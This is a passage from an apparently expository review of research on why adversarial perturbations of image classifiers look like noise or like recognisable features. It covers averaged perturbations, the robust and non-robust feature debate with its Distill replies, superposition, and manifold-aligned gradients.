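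Fort and Whitaker used this method to generate coherent scenes from prompts such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland and Cambridge on a winter night. Four independent runs per prompt produced the same kind of scene with different details. National flags were imperfect but recognisable. Fort and Whitaker also replaced the text with the embedding of an existing picture and recovered its main objects, layout and colours. The embedding compresses 150,528 pixel values into 512 numbers.

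They also report that the power spectrum of a generated picture falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Photographs have a similar spectrum. This similarity is weak evidence about the network, because the coarse grids themselves cause much of the fall. Filling every grid with random numbers would also give more power at low frequencies. A spectrum also doesn't record where the edges are, so a shapeless cloud texture can have the same spectrum as a street scene.

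Fort and Whitaker's comparison of partial methods is more useful. Changing pixels directly gave static. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and then adding the grids as well gave a natural-looking picture. They report that neither the grids nor the shifts and noise were sufficient alone. A single CLIP model was enough, with slightly worse results, but some CLIP models worked very badly for no obvious reason. The method therefore shows what certain standard models contain, but the same can't be assumed of all of them.

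The researchers also adjusted the search after seeing earlier results. They steered it away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because with CLIP the prompt otherwise tended to appear as words in the picture, and away from "multiple exposure", to avoid stacked images. The evidence is a gallery of the resulting pictures, which the researchers did not test on viewers who did not know the prompts.

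### One perturbation for many photographs

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (2020), changed the attack in a different way. They argued that a perturbation made for one photograph mostly reflects the peculiarities of that photograph. They therefore searched for a single perturbation p that pushes many photographs towards the same class:

maximise E[P(target class | x + p)] over p, with ‖p‖₂ ≤ 10

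where the average is over photographs x. They drew 256 photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set and left out any from the target class. Each step used 32 images, one of which was a fixed "seed" whose gradient counted for half the total. The search aimed for an average target probability of at least 0.8.

They also periodically fed the perturbation to the network's convolutional layers, located the regions that produced strong activity, multiplied the perturbation there by 5 and set the rest to zero. They then continued the search from the result.

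For the older network VGG-16, the perturbations contained shapes that people could associate with the target class, such as nails or centipedes. Different seeds gave different versions of these shapes. When Jalwana and colleagues covered the same region of every photograph with a plain patch, the centipede patterns gathered around that region. They show similar patterns for two classes on ResNet-50 and two other standard networks.

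The radius of 10 is a quarter of the usual 40, so class features can appear in a standard network's perturbation without a very large radius. But the pictures show only the perturbation, rescaled for viewing, so they are not evidence that an altered photograph would look like a nail.

The nail could not have come from photographs of the target class, because the set contained none. The refinement may have added structure, since it concentrates the pattern in a few regions. However, it uses a coarse map, which can affect the outline but not the fine detail, and the patterns had begun to emerge before it was applied. The greater weakness is that the examples were selected and come mostly from one network.

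### Averaging over many networks

Instead of averaging over photographs, Menn and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged over networks. They attacked the same image many times, using m networks and n noisy copies of the image for each, and took the mean of the resulting perturbations:

V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + noiseᵢⱼ)

They reasoned that the noise in a perturbation differs from network to network and should cancel, while any features the networks share should remain. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with ImageNet photographs and added a test with people.

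Both studies used several attacks. The table gives results for untargeted gradient-sign steps, which are ℓ∞ PGD without a random start, at radii of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet. For the last three rows, the researchers kept only the sign of each entry in the perturbation and set its size to the radius, so that all perturbations were equally large. The single-network figures in those rows come from networks other than the one attacked.

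| | Menn and Lee, CIFAR-10 | Menn and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Networks averaged | 66 | 270 |
| Noisy copies per network | 100 | 10 |
| Correct label by guessing | 10% | 5% |
| Correct label from one network's perturbation, by classifier | 9% | 5.5% |
| Correct label from the average, by classifier | 63% | 56.0% |
| Correct label from the average, by people | – | 80.7% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 94% | 81.8% |
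| Accuracy with one network's perturbation | 39% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy with the averaged perturbation | 21% | 13.2% |

To measure how well people recognised the perturbations, Menn and colleagues divided 200 averaged perturbations into four sets and asked twelve people per set to choose among 20 labels. This is much better evidence than the researchers' own impressions, but an answer counted as correct if it matched the class of the original photograph. In these untargeted attacks, the averaged perturbation looked like a negative of the object already in the picture, such as a shark with its light and dark areas reversed. Adding it lowers the shark's contrast, whereas attacks on robust models make parts of another class appear.

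Targeted attacks gave some evidence of new features. On MNIST, Menn and Lee obtained recognisable target digits even when they started from pure noise and averaged over 100 networks. On ImageNet, averaging made a Siamese cat more like a tiger, with orange fur and stronger stripes, and gave a hen a larger, redder comb. Menn and colleagues deliberately chose similar pairs of classes. For dissimilar pairs, such as a car and a snake, each network made the change differently and the features tended to cancel. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that targeted perturbations looked more meaningful as they combined more networks, up to 64.

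Several checks address the worry that the procedure created the structure. Without the added noise, the averages over 270 networks still showed the objects, though less clearly. The researchers also avoided clipping the altered images to the valid range. With clipping, a white pixel could only get darker, and this would have left a negative of the photograph in the perturbation.

A classifier labelling a perturbation "cat" doesn't show that the perturbation contains a visible cat. The test networks gave that label to averaged perturbations for cats on CIFAR-10, which were hard for people to recognise. But when Menn and Lee gave the same networks random noise, three of the four usually labelled it "cat" as well.

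The randomised smoothing results of Kaur and colleagues left open whether averaging gradients is enough to reveal recognisable features without training on noise. In an experiment that bears on this question, Menn and Lee attacked 1,000 noisy copies of an image with one standard network and averaged the results. Contours of the object emerged as the number of copies grew, but they were less complete than with many networks. Averaging alone can therefore reveal some structure, at least the outline of an object already in the image.

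### Hidden features or added structure

These results could mean that standard networks have recognisable features that the steepest direction hides, or that the smoothing and averaging produce the structure. Which explanation is right depends partly on which aspect of the picture is in question.

Direct Ascent Synthesis uses the same grids, shifts and noise for every prompt. These can explain why a picture has broad shapes and smooth shading, but the difference between a volcano for one prompt and Cambridge for another has to come from CLIP. The grids probably do explain much of why the volcano looks natural, because they select it from a large set of pictures that CLIP scores highly, most of which look like static.

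For averages over networks, a short calculation sets a limit. The overlap of the average with any fixed pattern s is the mean of the individual overlaps:

V · s = (1/m) Σᵢ (Vᵢ · s)

Averaging therefore can't introduce a pattern that is absent from every individual perturbation, but it can reveal a very faint one. Averaging over 270 networks shrinks independent noise by a factor of about √270, or 16. A pattern with only about 6% of the length of the noise in each original perturbation would therefore be as strong as the noise left in the average. Such a pattern is present in the networks' gradients, but it may have contributed little to the success of any one attack.

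In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They ran the same plain search, starting from a noisy grey picture, on standard CLIP models and on versions adversarially fine-tuned at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The search produced static with the standard models and recognisable pictures with the robust ones. When they instead optimised many randomly altered copies of the picture jointly, the standard model could also produce meaningful pictures, but those from the robust models were still clearly better.

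Their fine-tuning also provides indirect evidence that the standard encoder already held the relevant information. One version uses ImageNet photographs without labels or captions, and trains the new encoder to keep its output for an attacked photograph close to the original encoder's output for the unaltered one. Yet the robust models produced recognisable pictures from prompts naming famous paintings and public figures. The fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the encoder which pictures match those names, so it most likely learned this in the original CLIP training. Croce and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and suggest that fine-tuning makes the encoder rely more on features of this kind.

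Random alterations are a weaker constraint than they may seem. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) justifies them on the grounds that a picture of a bird should still match "bird" after a small change of position or colour. The same reasoning applies to every class, so the alterations give no information about what a bird looks like. But they do exclude patterns that work only at one exact position, which a standard network may respond to strongly.

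The most direct control for separating the two readings more cleanly would be to run each modified search on a network of the same design with random weights, or one trained on shuffled labels. If outlines still appear, they come from the search or the starting photograph. This control matters most for the untargeted averages, because even an untrained convolutional network's gradient could contain traces of the edges in its input. The MNIST experiment avoided this problem by starting from noise, but digits are much simpler than photographs.

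Scoring the visible and unnoticed parts of a finished picture separately would also help. A Direct Ascent Synthesis picture is a sum of grids, so researchers could remove the finest grids and check whether the picture's CLIP similarity to the prompt stays high. Viewers who don't know the prompt should then choose it from a list, as viewers did for the averaged ImageNet perturbations.

Menn and colleagues came closest to this kind of measurement. They separately applied the parts of the averaged perturbation inside and outside the object's outline. Across three attacks, the object part lowered accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while the background part, which covered a larger area, lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. Changes on the object therefore matter more, but the recognisable shape may not be the reason, because the region inside the outline can also contain patterns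 that nobody would recognise.

### What a noisy perturbation establishes

Much of what looks like noise in a standard network's perturbation is a precise pattern to which that particular network is extremely sensitive. In the ImageNet study, ResNet-50 classified 83.0% of the unaltered images correctly, and 82.0% after every value was randomly raised or lowered by 0.02. Its own noisy perturbation, at the same size, reduced accuracy to 0%, while the averaged perturbation, which has recognisable shapes, reduced it to 13.0%. For the other three networks, the averaged perturbation reduced accuracy far more than ResNet-50's did.

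If the search has worked properly, a noisy perturbation therefore shows that fine patterns are an efficient way to change that network's prediction for a given amount of pixel change. Fooling images also show that the network can assign a class a probability close to 1 when no recognisable object is present. Better search methods do not remove these differences from human vision.

Several modified searches found recognisable features in standard networks, so a noisy perturbation does not show that a network lacks them. It also does not show how much the network relies on fine patterns when it classifies ordinary photographs. That depends on how those patterns vary between photographs and whether they correlate with the label, as the theory of non-robust features proposes.

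## The explanation from robust and non-robust features

Standard training rewards a model for using anything in the images that helps it predict the label. If a faint, static-like pattern goes with the label "dog" in ordinary photographs, the model can learn it just as it learns snouts and ears. An attack changes the faint pattern because that takes the smallest change in pixels, and a viewer sees noise. Robust training makes such patterns useless because the attack at each training step reverses them. The model must rely on cues that survive small changes, so an attack has to make a change large enough for a person to see before the output moves. Tsipras and colleagues gave this explanation alongside the 2018 images and supported it with a small mathematical model.

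### One strong feature and many weak ones

In the model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers that stand in for pixels:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent normal values with mean ηy and variance 1

The first number is a strong feature, which usually agrees with the label. The other d numbers are weak features, and when η is small, each one alone is almost useless for predicting the label.

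To illustrate, take d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95 in their model. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so noise must shift it by more than three standard deviations to flip its sign. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only x₁. The first can stand for a standard model and the second for a robust one.

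To attack the standard model on an example of class +1 with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06, the attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.06. This moves the mean of these features from 0.03 to −0.03, the mean for the other class, and the model is now wrong 99.87% of the time. The change is tiny compared with the weak features' standard deviation of 1. The robust model keeps its 95% accuracy under attack because a shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of x₁.

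Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier avoids this problem on such data. If its accuracy on unaltered examples is at least 1 − δ, then its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2η or more is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. The attack gives the weak features the distribution of the wrong class, so relying on them, which helped on unaltered data, now reduces accuracy. They also proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier with a radius above 2η gives every weak feature a weight of zero, because the worst-case shift in a weak feature is larger than its mean.

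The last step is to raise the probe radius to 2, far beyond what either classifier needs to withstand.

| Example | Strong feature | Average of the weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member of class +1 | +1 | +0.03 |
| Typical member of class −1 | −1 | −0.03 |
| Class +1, attack on the standard model at radius 0.06 | +1 | −0.03 |
| Class +1, attack on the standard model at radius 2 | +1 | −1.97 |
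| Class +1, attack on the robust model at radius 2 | −1 | +0.03 |

The attack on the standard model pushes the weak average to −1.97, about 194 standard deviations past its usual value for the other class. The strong feature has not moved, and the result resembles neither class. This corresponds to the photograph of a dog covered in static. The attack on the robust model flips the strong feature and leaves the rest unchanged, so every value is still typical of real data. An observer who notices only the strong feature would mistake the result for the other class. But the weak features still point to class +1, and a classifier that used all the features would keep its original answer. A picture can therefore look like another class to a person and still lack the fine patterns that normally go with that class.

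The contrast is this clean partly because the standard model here ignores x₁ completely. The most accurate classifier for these data takes the sign of

2.94x₁ + 0.06(x₂ + … + x_{d+1})

and is right 99.95% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 2 ignores the size of the weights, so it would flip the strong feature as well as adding static. An ℓ2 attack would flip x₁ at a length of about 4.5 while shifting each weak feature by only 0.04, so the result would look much like the robust model's, although this classifier is fragile too. The 2018 images from standard models showed static under both norms. In real networks, fragile patterns must therefore account for more of the gradient than they do here, and the toy model does not explain why.

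Tsipras and colleagues also tested the idea on real digits, with linear classifiers that separate 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. The adversarially trained classifier, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. The sum of its absolute weights, which limits how much an ℓ∞ attack can change the output, was 13.7, against 41.1 for the standard classifier. Removing the weakly correlated pixels was enough for robustness on this simple task, since standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier even more robust than the adversarially trained one.

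### Definitions for any kind of feature

Pixels are too simple a unit for a deep network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes with labels +1 and −1:

- f is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
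- f is robustly useful if E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- f is a useful, non-robust feature if it meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

In the illustration above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under an attack of radius 0.06. The average of the weak features, scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95 under the same attack. The average is therefore the better predictor on unaltered data, but the attack makes it reliably wrong.

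These definitions do not mention people, so a robust feature may not be recognisable to them. It may also lie outside the object being classified. For example, blue sky behind a horse can be a robust feature.

### Two experiments on training data

Ilyas and colleagues tested the theory by changing the training data while keeping standard training.

In the first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image x with label y, they took a different, randomly chosen training image, altered it until its activations in the second-to-last layer of a robust network nearly matched those of x, and labelled the result y. The features that the robust network uses should then match those of x. Any other feature should keep its value from the random starting image and so be unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way, but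 with a standard network. They then trained new networks on each dataset and tested them on ordinary images, with and without ℓ2 attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack at 0.25 | Attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, data built with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, data built with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

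Standard training on the first new dataset produced a fairly robust classifier, though adversarial training produced a much more robust one. The control dataset's images mostly look like their random starting images, so a person would think the labels were wrong, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Networks with other architectures gave similar results, which makes it unlikely that the images just encoded the first network's weights.

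The second experiment isolates the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues used targeted PGD to alter each training image so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class t, then relabelled the image as t. They limited each change to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, or about two brightness levels per value on CIFAR-10. In one version, t was random, and in the other it was always the class after the true one on the list, so every altered airplane had the label "automobile". A network that learned from the visible object in this second version would misclassify ordinary test images.

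| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target, attack on a standard network | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class, attack on a standard network | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Random target, attack on a robust network | 25.2% | – |
| Next class, attack on a robust network | 5.8% | – |

The new networks were trained only on pictures that a person would call mislabelled, but they classified ordinary photographs far better than the 10% that guessing gives on CIFAR-10. In the next-class version, they could have learned either the visible object or the perturbation. A network that learned from the object would score well on the shifted labels, but the network in the third row got only 16.2% of them right. When the attacked network was robust, the result reversed, and accuracy was 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.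 A perturbation this small could not add much of the target class to an image when the attacked network was robust.

The noise in a standard network's perturbation therefore contains information about the target class that also holds for unaltered photographs. It is less clear how much a standard network relies on that information, because the new networks learned from data in which the visible cues were useless or misleading. The radius was also small, and the perturbation would probably differ in an image made at a probe radius of 4.7, the setting for CIFAR-10 in the 2018 study.

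### The replies

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments on this work in the online journal Distill. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling experiment, and no replication attempt failed. The disagreements were about what the results mean.

The perturbations might contain traces of robust features. With random targets, a visible feature starts out unrelated to the new label, so even a slight push towards the target class gives a network something to learn from. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model limited to these features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target data, so part of the effect comes from robust features. After training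 on the next-class data it reached 6.8%, which is below chance, because the robust features in that data still strongly indicate the original class and a small perturbation cannot change that. The 43.7% accuracy from the next-class data is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random-target data.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the first network has learned, which is called distillation, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019),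 in *Discussion and Author Responses*, largely accepted the description. In Wallace's data, a horse on grass might be labelled "frog" because the first network associates green with frogs, and the new network can learn that association. They argued that for the relabelled adversarial images, the features passed on must be in the perturbations, and that these features must also work on real photographs, or the new network would fail the test.

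The strongest challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who made perturbations that fool one network without containing anything another network can learn. The attack minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the true class, and the fᵢ are ten more networks of the same design with different random starting weights. The first term drives f towards the target, while the second keeps the other networks at the correct answer. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2.5, with the next class as the target.

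| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Network trained on the relabelled images, true labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Network trained on the relabelled images, shifted labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on these images learned from the visible object, not the perturbation. A standard network is therefore vulnerable to at least two kinds of perturbation. Some change patterns that predict the label in real photographs, and others exploit accidents of one network's training. Ordinary PGD finds a mixture of the two, and a viewer who sees only noise cannot tell how much of each is present.

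Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise even when the data have no fragile cue to learn. In this example, each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. Pixel values were near −1 or +1, so a simple linear rule withstands any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained to fit 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image after an ℓ∞ change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

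Two further objections concern the definition itself. Nakkiran pointed out that for any robust feature, one can construct a second function that has the same values on real images but changes sharply just beside them. The definition counts this function as non-robust, although it contains the same information about real images. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gave a more concrete example by mixing a useful, robust linear feature with a useless, fragile one. The mixture is still useful, but it is non-robust only because of the useless part. Goh contrasted this with an average of many weak cues, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where the fragile parts do predict the label.

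These objections affect how to interpret the pictures an attack produces. An attack on a standard network might produce static because the network's snout detector, though accurate on photographs, is erratic on images close to them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this kind of contamination cannot explain their results. If the attack had changed only the useless part of each feature, a new network trained on the altered images would have learned to associate the intact robust part with the wrong label and failed on ordinary images. The reply shows that some of the static is predictive, but the network may also have contaminated features. In their response to Nakkiran, they also said they had never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from useful features.

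### Whether non-robust features help with other tasks

All of these experiments used networks trained to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed a stricter test, in which a feature counts as useful only if it also helps with other kinds of learning. They built robust and non-robust datasets with the feature-matching method, then trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of one image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on top of what each network had learned.

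Li and colleagues reported each result as a fraction of the accuracy that the same method reaches with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four results was 0.79 for the robust data and 0.31 for the non-robust data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust data gave 0.65 with labels but 0.14 with diffusion, while the robust data gave 0.88 and 0.86. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of learning than like real features of the images.

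The conclusion depends on what "real" means. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to teach it a faint pattern, however well that pattern predicts the label, because leaving the pattern out adds almost nothing to the error. The random crops and colour changes used in contrastive learning may also destroy the pattern. The results show that non-robust features are specialised, which is consistent with the finding that such features predict labels. The results also support the intuition that a visible snout contains more general information about a photograph than the static does.

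Li and colleagues also re-examined the first dataset experiment with AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks. Standard training with labels on a robustified dataset gave 18.9% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, close to the original 21.9%. Accuracy was 12.4% against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, and one of the label-free methods gave 0.2%. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore does not reliably produce a robust network, and some of the fragility must come from how networks learn.

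### Features that share directions

A rival account places the fragility inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with n outputs has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, however, a network can store many more than n by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is superposition. Activating feature i by an amount aᵢ then also activates feature j by

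aᵢ · (fᵢ · fⱼ)

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two directions, each of length 1. On ordinary images this interference is small, and the network can learn to ignore it.

An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1. Activating each of them by 0.01 raises the target by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, as much as activating the target itself by 1. If the attacker can change the 1,000 features independently, the whole change has a length of only 0.32. None of these features needs to be related to the target class, and the attacker can do the same at every layer.

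Gorton and Lewis first tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network represents more of the features when they are made rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to attack generally rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where features formed pairs with opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the standard network had about twice the average overlap of the robust one.

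The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody knows the true features of a ResNet. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s with ℓ2 training radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder re-describes a layer's activity using a few active features from a large learned set. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images in the last stage of the network (about 351 versus 126).

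Neither measurement establishes the cause. A robust network whose activity varied along fewer directions would be easier to reconstruct even if its features overlapped just as much. Any unusual image might activate extra features, and the comparison did not include randomly perturbed images. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they cannot say how much of its fragility comes from superposition, though they suggest it may be the main cause. On their account, the relabelling experiment works because the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful elsewhere.

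### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that robust training, besides removing fragile features, can discard robust features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

Their mathematical model has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes has one in common. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. An example has two shared features, one for each rival class, and each of these also raises the score of that rival. When the model compares the correct class with its strongest rival, the larger shared feature cancels and only the smaller one counts in favour of the correct answer. The smaller of two such values has a mean of μ − σ/√π, while the class's own feature has a mean of μ. An ℓ∞ attack of radius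 ε takes 2ε from each. Training therefore drops the shared features once ε exceeds

½(μ − σ/√π)

but keeps the class's own feature until ε reaches μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the two limits are about 0.36 and 0.5. Wei and colleagues also proved that keeping the shared features would make the correct class more likely to win under attack, so dropping them lowers the training loss at the expense of robust accuracy.

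To look for this in real networks, they measured how much each feature in the second-to-last layer contributes to each class's score on attacked test images. They then added up the similarities between classes, so a higher total means the network uses more shared features. On CIFAR-10, at the point in training when each network was most robust, the total was 25.6 for a training radius of 8/255, 18.9 for 12/255 and 17.5 for 16/255. The total also fell when training continued too long. For the radius of 8/255, it fell from 25.6 to 9.0, while accuracy under attack fell from 47.8% to 42.5%.

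Standard networks do not necessarily use the most shared features. Wei and colleagues found lower totals for standard networks than for robust ones, but the comparison is imperfect because they computed the standard networks' totals from unaltered images. Among robust networks, a larger training radius seems to leave fewer shared features, at least over the range they tested.

### What each account predicts about the images

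If robust features are what make an image recognisable, a standard network with some stable layers should give partly recognisable results. In their replies on Distill, Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, relative to the usual distance between the outputs for two photographs. They found that the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet, both older standard networks, were almost as stable as those of a robust ResNet-50, and used this to explain why VGG is good at style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture. This stability might also explain why Jalwana and colleagues found nails and centipedes in perturbations for VGG-16, but nobody in the Distill discussion tested the link on adversarial examples.

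The non-robust feature account and the superposition account both predict noise from a standard network but differ on what the noise consists of. If it consists of non-robust features, its patterns should also be faintly present in real photographs of the target class. If it comes from superposition, it should be a sum of faint traces of many features, most of them unrelated to that class. Researchers could use a sparse autoencoder to list the features that a perturbation activates, then check whether ordinary photographs of the target class activate the same ones. If the noise instead comes from accidents of training, like those that Nakkiran exploited, there should be no such overlap, and the accidents should also differ from one network to the next.

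When Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations over many networks, much of the static cancelled. Patterns from the data should have survived the averaging, so much of one network's static probably comes from chance in training or from overlaps that differ between networks. But some of it must be shared, since ordinary PGD perturbations also fool newly trained networks.

The three-class model of Wei and colleagues predicts that robust networks trained with a larger radius should produce images dominated by parts that belong to one class alone, such as antlers or a mane, with fewer parts that several classes share. They saw something similar in heat maps of the regions that matter to the classifier. For one attacked photograph of a car, the network at its most robust responded to most of the car, including a wheel, while the overtrained network responded only to the curved roof. They did not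 make large-epsilon images, so the prediction is untested there. If it holds, a truck in such an image could lack wheels because wheels do little to distinguish a truck from a car, so their absence would not show that wheels are a fragile cue or that the network failed to detect them.

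## The explanation from gradient direction and the distribution of images

Setting pixels at random almost always produces static, and a photograph of a dog stays plausible only under particular changes, such as turning the dog's head or darkening its coat. Researchers therefore often assume that natural images lie near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Following a model's input gradient turns one plausible image into another if the gradient points along this surface, but adds static if it points away from it.

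*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) develops this idea into an explanation of perceptually aligned gradients, the input gradients in which people see meaningful parts of an image or class. An older, probabilistic account treats a classifier's outputs as an implicit model of what images of each class look like.

### Noise on and off the manifold

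At an image x on the manifold, the directions along the manifold form the tangent space. Let P be the operation that keeps the part of a vector inside the tangent space and removes the rest. A small noise vector u is on-manifold if Pu = u and off-manifold if Pu = 0. Any other noise vector u is the sum of an on-manifold part, Pu, and an off-manifold part, u_off = u − Pu.

Let f be one output of a model and g its input gradient at x. Srinivas and colleagues define two properties, each with a number ρ between 0 and 1:

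- f is off-manifold robust if E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ · E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²], where u is random normal noise.
- g is aligned with the manifold if ‖g − Pg‖² ≤ ρ‖g‖².

When ρ is small, the first property means that little of the model's response to noise comes from the off-manifold part, and the second means that little of the gradient points off the manifold. They prove that the two properties are equivalent, with the same ρ, as the standard deviation σ of the noise shrinks to zero. For tiny noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is close to g · u, whose square averages σ²‖g‖². The same step for the off-manifold part gives an average of σ²‖g − Pg‖². Dividing the second average by the first turns the first property into the second.

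The small-noise condition matters because the manifold may curve, so larger noise that starts at right angles to the surface can land on another part of it. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the result to hold at somewhat larger noise levels, but a large-epsilon attack moves the image much farther than that. Strictly, the theorem covers only the first step of PGD away from a photograph. The theorem also does not explain why robust models have either property.

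### Signal and distractor

A gradient along the manifold could still change irrelevant things, such as the carpet behind a cat. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the pixels whose distribution is the same for every class. They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the exact probability of every image under every class. Its gradient is

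∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − Σ p(j|x) ∇ log p(x|j) (sum over all classes j)

Each term ∇ log p(x|j) is a score, the direction in which images of class j become more probable, and it lies along the manifold. At a distractor pixel, every class has the same entry d in its score, so the right-hand side is d minus a weighted average of d, which is zero. The ideal classifier's gradient therefore lies on what they call the signal manifold. They hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when the gradients lie on this manifold.

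By this definition, the signal doesn't have to be part of the object. If blue sky often appears with horses in a dataset, it is part of the signal, so even an ideal classifier's gradient would add it. Srinivas and colleagues also note that some tasks have no distractor. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit matters and the background is blank, while in a dataset with many varied classes, almost any background is informative about the label. The gradient may then highlight nearly everything, so it is a poor guide to which parts matter most.

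### Why robust training might favour the manifold

Adversarial training and gradient penalties treat all directions in pixel space alike, so it is not obvious why they should affect off-manifold directions more. Srinivas and colleagues answer with the gradient-norm penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez. Because the two parts of the gradient are at right angles, the objective splits:

E[ L(x, y) + λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖² ]

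The first term measures errors on real images, which all lie on the manifold. A network needs some slope along the manifold to tell a dog from a cat, so shrinking g_on eventually causes errors. Shrinking g_off doesn't, because no training image lies in those directions. A moderate penalty should therefore mainly remove the off-manifold part, while a heavy one should also reduce the on-manifold part and the accuracy. This argument only works if the network can adjust the two parts separately.

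The result is exact for linear models. If training penalizes the squared size of the weights, the best weight vector is a weighted sum of the training images, so it has no component in any direction perpendicular to all of them. For example, a pixel that is black in every training image gets a weight of zero, so an attack would not brighten it. This removes one way for a perturbation to mislead a viewer about what the model uses.

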